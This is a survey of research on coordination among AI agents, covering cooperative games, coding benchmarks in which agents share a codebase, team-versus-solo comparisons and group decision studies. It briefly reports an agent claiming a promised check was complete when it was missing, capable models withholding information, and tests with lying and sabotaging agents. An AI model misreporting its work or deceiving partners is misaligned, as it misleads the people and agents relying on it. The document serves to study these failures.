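A designer can instead train an agent with a varied population of partners. The designer then needs no list of symmetries or fixed way of interpreting actions, but the population has to include partners like those the agent will meet. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and training many agents takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues tried this on Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because the approach also fails in the lever game. If every partner in the population prefers some lever with a reward of 1, the agent has no reason to try the one with a reward of 0.9.

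### Overcooked V2 and Yokai

In Overcooked, another popular benchmark, two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents in the original game failed with new partners mostly because the partners led them into situations absent from their training, and much less because of incompatible conventions. The researchers therefore built a version in which the recipe changes at random and only one cook can see it.

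In two of the six layouts, the informed cook can demonstrate the recipe by putting the right ingredient in a shared pot. In two others, either cook can use a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the last two, the informed cook can only make signals that have no fixed meaning, and the pair has to work out a code by seeing which deliveries succeed. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a confused pair can finish with a negative score.

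The table gives average scores. All columns after the first are for partners from separate runs. The last two are for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Chirra and colleagues tested in 2026.

| Layout | Self-play agent with its training partner | Self-play agents in cross-play | Best earlier method in cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
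| Demonstration, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Button, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Button, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| New code, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| New code, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Agents trained on a wider range of situations scored the 112 in the first row, but they scored below zero on the last four layouts. Other-play never scored above 62.

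In the card game Yokai, players look at face-down cards, remember them and move them into groups by colour, with few ways to tell each other what they saw. With nine cards and perfect memory, agents trained by self-play scored 7.5 with their training partners but 1.6 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they hadn't trained with. Training with a method called other-play raised the cross-play score to 4.8. In the version with imperfect memory, agents trained with other-play scored zero even with their training partners.

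### Language models in simple games

Language models don't need to practise a game from scratch, because they can read its rules and reason about a partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested how well this works in nine small games. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with another copy of itself, did badly in seven, with failure rates between 4% and 53%. The researchers wanted rates near zero because the games were simple. In the cat-and-dog game, the Grok pair averaged −0.75, less than Alice could get by ending the game at once. Grok usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

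The models also wrote complete programs for playing the games, each in a single attempt. In the cat-and-dog game, programs by five models averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when paired with another program by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with one by a different model. Some programs ranked cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they matched cat to "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and matched cat to "off".

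It helped when the researchers gave the models a short written rule to avoid any signal that they could replace with a different, equally good one. In a later trial with four models as Alice and Bob, every pairing scored the safe 5. But the rule also discouraged useful conventions. Over ten rounds of a similar game, Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 by working out a code with its copy as they played. With the rule, it took the safe option every time and scored 50. In a game about crossing a fragile bridge, where only one player at a time should stay on the bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each copy waited for the other.

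### Coding agents

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results with newer models and a different setup. They gave each model a description of the game and a coding program, such as Codex or Claude Code. The model had up to two hours to write a policy as code, test it by having it play with itself, and revise it based on the results. It was told to make the policy work well with independently written partners, but had none to test with. It also had no internet access and couldn't read the game's source code. The researchers ran each model six times, each time in a new workspace with a differently worded prompt. They then paired the finished policies and ran 1,024 games per pairing, with no further input from the models.

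GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 beat every earlier method in cross-play on all six Overcooked V2 layouts and all three versions of Yokai. In nine-card Yokai with imperfect memory, they scored 6.5 and 6.9 respectively, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people over 25 games. With 16 cards, both scored 8.0, while ordinary self-play had scored zero.

The models' programs often learned about the partner during the game. In one of GPT-6 Astra's kitchen programs, the informed cook places a marker, watches which ingredient the other cook adds, and reuses markers that have worked. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, the other cook infers that the dish is wrong. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs considers 17 possible meanings of the partner's position and direction, and updates their probabilities after deliveries.

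Better models account for much of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten environments even when it wrote its program in one attempt, without running it. Revising after test games also helped. For each of three models in all ten environments, the final program had a higher cross-play score than the first one submitted. The instruction to prepare for unfamiliar partners mattered too. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs with larger gaps between self-play and cross-play scores.

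The two sets of results are compatible. A program playing Overcooked V2 can try another signal if its partner misunderstands the first, whereas Alice in the cat-and-dog game has only one chance. As a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol beat all earlier methods on every Overcooked V2 layout, but when it played Alice directly, it removed the wall only 6% to 11% of the time, less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of cases when it had the most time to reason, and never when it had the least.

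### Combining code with self-play in Hanabi

Coding agents did less well in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long series of hints and plays implies. Neural networks can learn to do this over billions of moves. The researchers also gave the agents a written description of the basic H-Group conventions, which many human players use.

The agents also played test games with two kinds of unfamiliar partner besides those from separate runs. One was a pair of bots from the AH2AC2 benchmark that were trained on records of more than 147,000 games between people. The other was Will-Hanabi, a program that Hanabi players wrote to follow the H-Group conventions.

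| Agent | Separate run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid in the last row is a neural network that learns by self-play but pays a penalty for departing from a coding agent's policy. Its training minimises

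self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

where the imitation loss is larger the less probability the network gives to the action that the code would choose. The code steers the network toward conventions that people use, and self-play improves how well it uses them. With Will-Hanabi, the hybrid scored more than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi gets with a copy of itself.

### Shared habits

Two runs of one model share the same training, so cross-play between them may partly measure common habits rather than the ability to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, cat-and-dog programs that Gemini 3 Pro wrote in separate runs scored a perfect 10 with each other, but −1.63 with other models' programs. Runs of the same model don't always share habits, since separate programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 together. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical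 copy made it overconfident. It removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals.

Pairing models from different companies is therefore a better test. Chirra and colleagues found that mixed pairs also beat the best earlier cross-play scores in the Overcooked V2 and Yokai environments they tested. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the strongest combination. The mixed pairs' scores can't be explained by a habit peculiar to one model, though the models could all share a habit that explains them.

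The older models had such a habit in a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can tell the second which one by choosing A or C. Either code earns 10 if the players agree on it, while the safe choice, B, earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all matched A to 1 and C to 2. This is better than methods that ignore labels and take the safe 8, but it depends on the partners seeing the same labels. For example, alphabetical order would favour the cat in English but the dog in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

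Chirra and colleagues checked whether the newer models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts or describe what made them difficult. Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six but couldn't draw any of them exactly. In one of two new kitchens the researchers designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while agents trained through self-play scored 90 and 31. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' success.

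These checks don't rule out more general habits. GPT-6 Astra's marker program, for example, starts with a code based on where things are in the kitchen, then prefers markers that have worked. A shared first guess and learning during the game probably both help, and the experiments can't separate their effects. One of the nine small games comes closer to separating them, because a common habit of matching words doesn't help in it. Alice presses a button that shows Bob a signal, but neither knows which button produces which signal. When paired with other models' programs, the older models' programs averaged 51 over ten rounds, about what they could get by playing safe. Testing the newer coding agents on this game would show how much they still depend on habit.

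### Bots in place of people

Bots trained on human games are cheap to test with and give repeatable results, and they can reveal failures that ordinary cross-play misses. In Hanabi, agents trained by self-play with added randomness scored almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own, but only 11.64 with the human-trained bots. Hu and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop when 20 members of a board game club played with their bots. Their self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with people, even though the researchers let pairs keep their points after a third mistake. Their other-play bot averaged 15.75 with people.

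A bot trained on games between people has learned little about how a person responds to an unfamiliar AI partner. People can change how they read hints after a few surprises. They also often create conventions during a game, and Hu and colleagues noted that off-belief learning doesn't capture these. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

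Human players also differ from one another. The written H-Group conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with Will-Hanabi by more than 5 points, but didn't improve its score with the bots trained on human games. A high score with one of these bots is evidence that an agent can coordinate with the group of players the bot represents, but other groups may use the same hints differently.

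## Experiments comparing one agent with several on the same work

One agent can do most kinds of work alone, such as writing both halves of a program, though some tasks, like the card game Hanabi, need at least two players. When one agent is enough, researchers can measure how much adding agents helps or hurts by giving the same job to a single agent and to a pair or team. If the team does worse, its members lost more by having to interact than they gained by dividing the work.

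The comparison is fair only if both sides have similar resources. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, account for most of the cost. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because each agent needs its own copy of the background information and the agents also write to each other. So a team that scores slightly higher may be no better than a single agent given the same number of tokens. Time matters too, since two agents working at once may finish sooner.

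Information is harder to equalise. An agent working alone has read all the instructions, while each agent in a pair may have read only its own half. A difference between their results then combines the effect of splitting the information with the effect of having to discuss it.

### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated these two effects with mazes on a 6-by-6 grid. They first gave a single agent the complete map. They then gave a single agent two copies, each with a random half of the cells hidden, so it had to combine them. Finally, they gave two agents running the same model one incomplete copy each, and the agents had to agree on every move in conversation. An agent or pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise the fraction of the shortest route it had covered. For example, stopping two steps short on an eight-step route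 scored 0.75.

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when they could see the whole maze. Combining two incomplete maps lowered the scores of about a third of them. Dividing the maps between two agents lowered the scores of nearly all of them, so most of the loss came from the conversation between agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the task was also much easier than real work.

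In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave coordinates with the row first, without saying so. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so its partner didn't notice and put the column first. The partner reported a wall at (1,2), meaning column 1, row 2. The first agent took this as row 1, column 2, and accepted it even though its own map showed an open path there.

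The opening message had a large effect. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 defined a coordinate system and read out its whole map when it spoke first, but tended to imitate its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. Two GPT-4.1 mini agents also did substantially better when o3 wrote the opening message and they carried on without it. o3 had seen only half of the map, so it couldn't have just told them the route. When o3 joined a conversation that two weak agents had started, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

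A model that collaborates well on one task may do badly on another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. The o3 model reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication and saw that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that were willing to help but not very good at it.

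### Two features in one program

Software is convenient for studying collaboration because automated tests can check the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a library. For example, one feature makes images editable and the other adds backups, and both change the code that converts images for storage.

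The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and compatible. For each library version, the researchers wrote a joint solution that contains all its features and passes all the tests. But in 77% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflicted, so two agents usually couldn't succeed by ignoring each other.

In the solo condition, one agent implements both features. In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. An evaluation program then merges the two sets of changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

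In January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate for one agent working alone. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messaging made no statistically significant difference to the success rate, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on it. It did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 52% of other runs. Agents that named exact files and line numbers also had fewer conflicts. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one failed run, two agents avoided editing the same lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

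Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes:

- Expectation, 42%. An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In one run, both agents announced where they would change a file, and the first then wrote its code as if the second's would not exist.
- Commitment, 32%. An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it complete, but the check was missing from the merged code.
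- Communication, 26%. The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

The exact shares are uncertain, since 42% is only 21 runs. Still, the largest group is a failure of mutual modelling, in which the agent received the information but didn't plan around it. The researchers suspect that training contributes to this. Developers train models to check claims rather than trust them, but an agent can't check code in a workspace it can't open. A promise is more useful if the partner can verify part of it, for example by seeing the exact name and inputs of a new function.

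### Adding a lead

In May 2026, the CooperBench project repeated the tasks with GPT-5.5 and two new arrangements. In one, the two agents shared Git, the standard system for tracking and merging versions of code, so each could fetch the other's work. In the other, one agent led, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. The lead combined both features and reran the tests before submitting.

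| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Team with a lead | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The pair's results were much closer to the solo agent's than in January, but the model, the agent software and the agents' access to each other's code had all changed, so the experiment doesn't show which changes helped. The software probably matters. On a sample of about 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 agents running in Codex passed 54% alone and 50% in pairs. With a different agent program, the same model passed 56% alone and 42% in pairs.

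In 32% of the pairs with shared Git, both agents finished with identical patches (sets of changes to the code). CooperBench describes agents that kept fetching each other's work until both had the solution to one feature and had lost the other. This is the opposite of the January problem, in which agents took too little account of their partner's code. It never happened in teams with a lead, whose job was to produce a single version containing both features. The lead resolved most of the conflicts, which arose in 79% of tasks.

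Relying on a lead made the team slower than one agent, even though its members worked in parallel. The lead typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after its partner had finished, about as long as the partner had worked in total. The lead was also a single point of failure. In 87% of the team's failures, no tests could run, usually because the combined code was broken.

The project also removed parts of the team's setup one at a time. With the full setup, the team passed 31 of 50 tasks. It passed 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad, both below the pair's rate on the full set of tasks. Having a lead was therefore not enough without a shared record of the work. Removing the formal rules for updating each other raised the result to 35 of 50, perhaps because the lead had been using turns to remind its partner to mark items as done. Every version kept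 the lead, so these tests don't measure how much the lead contributed.

The team's advantage over one agent is modest, at about 6 points, or roughly 2.1 standard errors if the two results came from independent samples. Sixteen tasks are missing from the team's total, and counting them as failures would lower its success rate to 60%. The project also had no record of token use. A single agent might have done as well if it had used the team's extra tokens to check its own work.

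### Developers with separate requests

The CooperBench agents knew they had a teammate, but in a large company, two developers may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents 155 tasks built to study this situation.

The researchers call 85 of these tasks contradictory, meaning the two requests need incompatible edits to the same code, although a more careful design can satisfy both. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capitalization and another wants an option to sort in descending order. If each agent replaces the same line with its own version, one request is lost. The other 70 tasks are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code have to fit together. Such a task would fail if one agent wrote a function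 that returns a list while the other wrote code that expects a dictionary.

The table shows how Claude Opus 4.8 did on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Token use is relative to one agent given both requests, with the figure for contradictory tasks listed first.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00, 1.00 |
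| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18, 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17, 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% | 1.14, 1.21 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42, 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74, 1.31 |

Six combinations of agent software and open-weight models gave similar results. When two agents unaware of each other replaced one agent with both requests, average success fell from 60% to 19% on the contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on the complementary tasks.

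The agents could usually do their own part of the work. When they worked at the same time on contradictory tasks, in 58% of the failures each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed both sets. When Opus 4.8 agents could debug against the real tests for their own request, their joint success rose only to 38%, compared with 98% for one agent given both requests and all the tests.

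The last row of the table suggests that much of the loss came from not knowing what the other developer wanted. Agents with a message channel could have asked, and most discussed the right code. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks. But agents mainly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Some agents agreed on a correct design and still failed, for instance because each left the merging to the other.

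When agents received each other's requests, they usually made one agent responsible for the disputed code, and the share of runs with conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. In 15% of their conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, so some of the improvement came from having a single agent do all the work.

When agents took turns instead of working at once, they recovered most of the loss and used about the same number of tokens. The second agent still sometimes overwrote the first one's work, and showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Agents that could see that another agent had written a piece of code often treated it as a failed attempt at their own task, whereas without the history they sometimes built on it.

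Because the researchers selected tasks in which separate solutions clash, their figures don't show how often agents in real companies would get in each other's way. Similar problems appear outside software. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated household chores that involved, for example, sharing one knife or passing objects across a table. A central planner that combined everyone's information did better than agents planning for themselves, and letting the agents talk to each other closed only part of the gap.

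### Dividing a fixed budget

The losses seen on a coding benchmark may not occur in other kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

In the simplest kind of team, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent divided the work and checked the results. Agents in a decentralised team debated as peers, and a hybrid team had both a central agent and some direct exchanges between workers. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the solo agent.

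The table gives the solo agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

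In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read a company's filings and a third assessed its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. The solo agent covered these subjects one at a time and less thoroughly.

The steps for crafting an object in Minecraft depend on each other. To make a stone wall, the solo agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, though this was instantaneous. A second agent checked the inventory, which all the agents could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Sending messages also used up steps that the solo agent could spend on the task.

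Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, performance changed by only −0.3%, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Kim and colleagues, whose study was published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance when one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. A single agent had almost the same success rate in financial analysis as in command-line work, but teams helped greatly with financial analysis and hardly at all with command-line work. In office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, decentralised teams still did slightly better. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than how well one agent does it.

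The researchers' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. It was much worse at predicting success rates, explaining about 37% of their variation. Two of the benchmarks, which cover fixing software and using the command line, had only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there may be due to chance.

The study also estimates that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' logs, not from counts of failed tasks. The teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the solo agent. The error estimates didn't significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination.

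### Larger groups

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They could share findings on a forum and review each other's work. Using the Claude Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many flaws per token.

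However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code to which the independent agents had been restricted. Within that code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the methods complemented each other. The group's main advantage may have been the freedom to choose where to look, which a developer could also give to independent agents. Agents in the group specialised and built tools, and Anthropic expects such coordination to become more valuable. The work suits a group because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't stop other agents from finding more.

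Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, a job whose parts depend on each other much more. Agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and the researchers recorded the fraction that the group merged. They also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

Groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a small fraction of their changes, and that fraction fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of code sharing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

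All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and action too fast for a human player, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of a good product. The experiment also didn't test a single agent working alone, so it can't establish whether 80 agents built a better game than one would have. It does show that newer models are better at avoiding conflicts, mostly because their agents depend less on each other.

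### When a second agent pays

The clearest gains came from work that agents could divide into parts and do without consulting each other, such as analysing different aspects of a company. When the parts had to fit together, making one agent responsible for the combined result helped, as in the CooperBench teams. Pairs did worst when both agents changed the same thing at once and neither knew all the requirements.

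Engineering advice from 2026 mostly agrees. Anthropic recommends starting with one agent and says that some teams spent months building elaborate systems before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. It suggests dividing work by the information each task requires. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for its choices. In one of the company's experiments, separate planning, coding, testing and reviewing agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. If two subagents need constant back-and-forth, the company advises combining their work in one agent.

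Anthropic sees three good reasons to add an agent. A subagent can read a long document and return a short summary, which keeps irrelevant detail out of the main agent's context. Several agents can search more widely than one, although they often take longer in total. An agent with more than about 20 tools may have trouble choosing between them, so it can help to divide the tools among specialists. These limits change as models improve. For example, some agents can now look up tools when they need them, so there is less reason to divide them.

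A second agent can also usefully check finished work, because it doesn't need to know how the first agent did it. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has one agent write all the code and another review it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan reports that the review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the writer's context. It then has less to read and is more likely to question the writer's assumptions. These are a company's figures for its own product, and they don't include a comparison with one agent that uses the same number of tokens to reread its own code.

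Yan calls loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction". Cognition does let a manager agent divide large jobs among other agents and combine the results, but making this work took considerable effort. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and agents acted as if the agents they had started had access to all the same information.

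For agents that serve users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a multi-agent design. But a designer can replace several agents with one only if they have authority over all the agents' work. Mediratta and colleagues point out that an agent collecting requests from thousands of independent developers would become a bottleneck. Those developers' agents have to coordinate, even if one agent with all the requests would do better on any particular pair of requests.

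## Experiments on shared judgment and responsibility in groups of agents

Agents that share a goal often have to decide things together, such as which candidate to hire or whether a program is ready to release. Capable agents can still decide badly if the only one who knows an important fact doesn't mention it, or if each leaves a problem for another to fix.

### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study facts that group members leave unmentioned. The facts every member knows favour a wrong option, while facts known to only one member each show that another is right. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose among three places to go in an emergency.

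| Place | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and its hotels have supplies | The river is just below the bridge (agent 1). A dam upstream is about to release water (agent 2) |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it has shelter and volunteers | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel (agent 3). A huge fire has blocked the truck (agent 4) |
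| North Hill | A driveway and trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

The driveway to North Hill is the only route left, because water from the dam will soon reach the bridge and there is a fire on the way to the tunnel. But North Hill looks worst from the shared facts, and no agent can work out the right answer from its own private fact. For example, the height of the river matters mainly because of the dam, which a different agent knows about. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

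Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks with 15 models. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use the private facts once they heard them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 4%, but 93% when the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message. Asking agents to share everything worked less well. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups asked to do so scored 47%, compared with 73% for a single agent with all the facts.

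A short procedure helped more. For two rounds, each agent named one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. Groups using three different models scored between 73% and 80%, up from between 4% and 17%. Telling one of the four agents to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

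Groups of people have the same difficulty. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites an analysis of 65 studies in which groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones. These groups were far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test with newer models. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but 17–36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes about 31% of the time, so even after discussion, the other models did little better than guessing, or worse.

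### When to believe a single source

Anthropic also tested whether agents believe a source that lies. A listening agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it can find out because the liar's reports eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

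Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusts every report and with one that ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second, better policy. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

If a developer responded by making agents more sceptical of each other in general, they would lose less to the lying scout. But they would also be more likely to dismiss the decisive fact in a hidden profile, because it comes from one agent and no other agent can confirm it. Making agents more trusting would help with the hidden profile but leave them more exposed to the liar.

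An agent could do well on both tests by distrusting only sources that others have contradicted, because honest scouts contradict the liar but nobody contradicts the agent that knows about the fire. This rule would fail against a liar who sticks to subjects that nobody else can check. People deal with such liars partly through reputations, courts and peer review, and Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have equivalents.

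### Averaging away the expert

A group can also give its best-informed member too little weight, even after hearing what that member has to say. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a study from Stanford, Emory and Apple. Teams of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon, and one of the four had NASA's explanations of how useful each item was. The researchers measured error by how far each item was from its place in NASA's ranking.

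After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's would have been alone. It was about the same, 82% higher, when the researchers told the team who the expert was, so identifying the expert was not the agents' main problem. In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater was little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in temperature-controlled spacesuits. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. Teams whose members compromised more tended to do worse, and larger teams fell further behind their expert.

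Averaging also limits the harm a bad member can do. Suppose an expert ranks an item 14th and three teammates rank it 6th. Their average is 8th, so the expert moves the result only a quarter of the way from 6th to 14th. A saboteur's ranking would have no more influence. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. They suspect that the same habit of averaging explains both findings. But no agent in the sabotage test had expert knowledge, so the test doesn't show whether a team could resist a saboteur while also making use of an expert.

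These exercises used small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The researchers also tested newer models on five standard benchmarks and reported that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ideal team would have scored 47.5%. The real team scored 28%, almost the same as its best member's 29%. It scored 36% when the researchers named the expert for each question, but they had identified the expert by checking who was right, which isn't possible in ordinary use.

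### Copies that choose alike

Asking several agents helps most when they make different mistakes. If N forecasters are equally good and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time and one agent alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

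Mixing models helps, but only up to a point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that are accurate or come from the same developer. It is less clear how much of this correlation is a fault of the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero, depending on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models and which models and questions the analyst includes. For example, two forecasters may both miss a surprise election result simply because it was hard to predict.

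Copies also act alike when there is no right answer. In an early version of Anthropic's experiment on building a game, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

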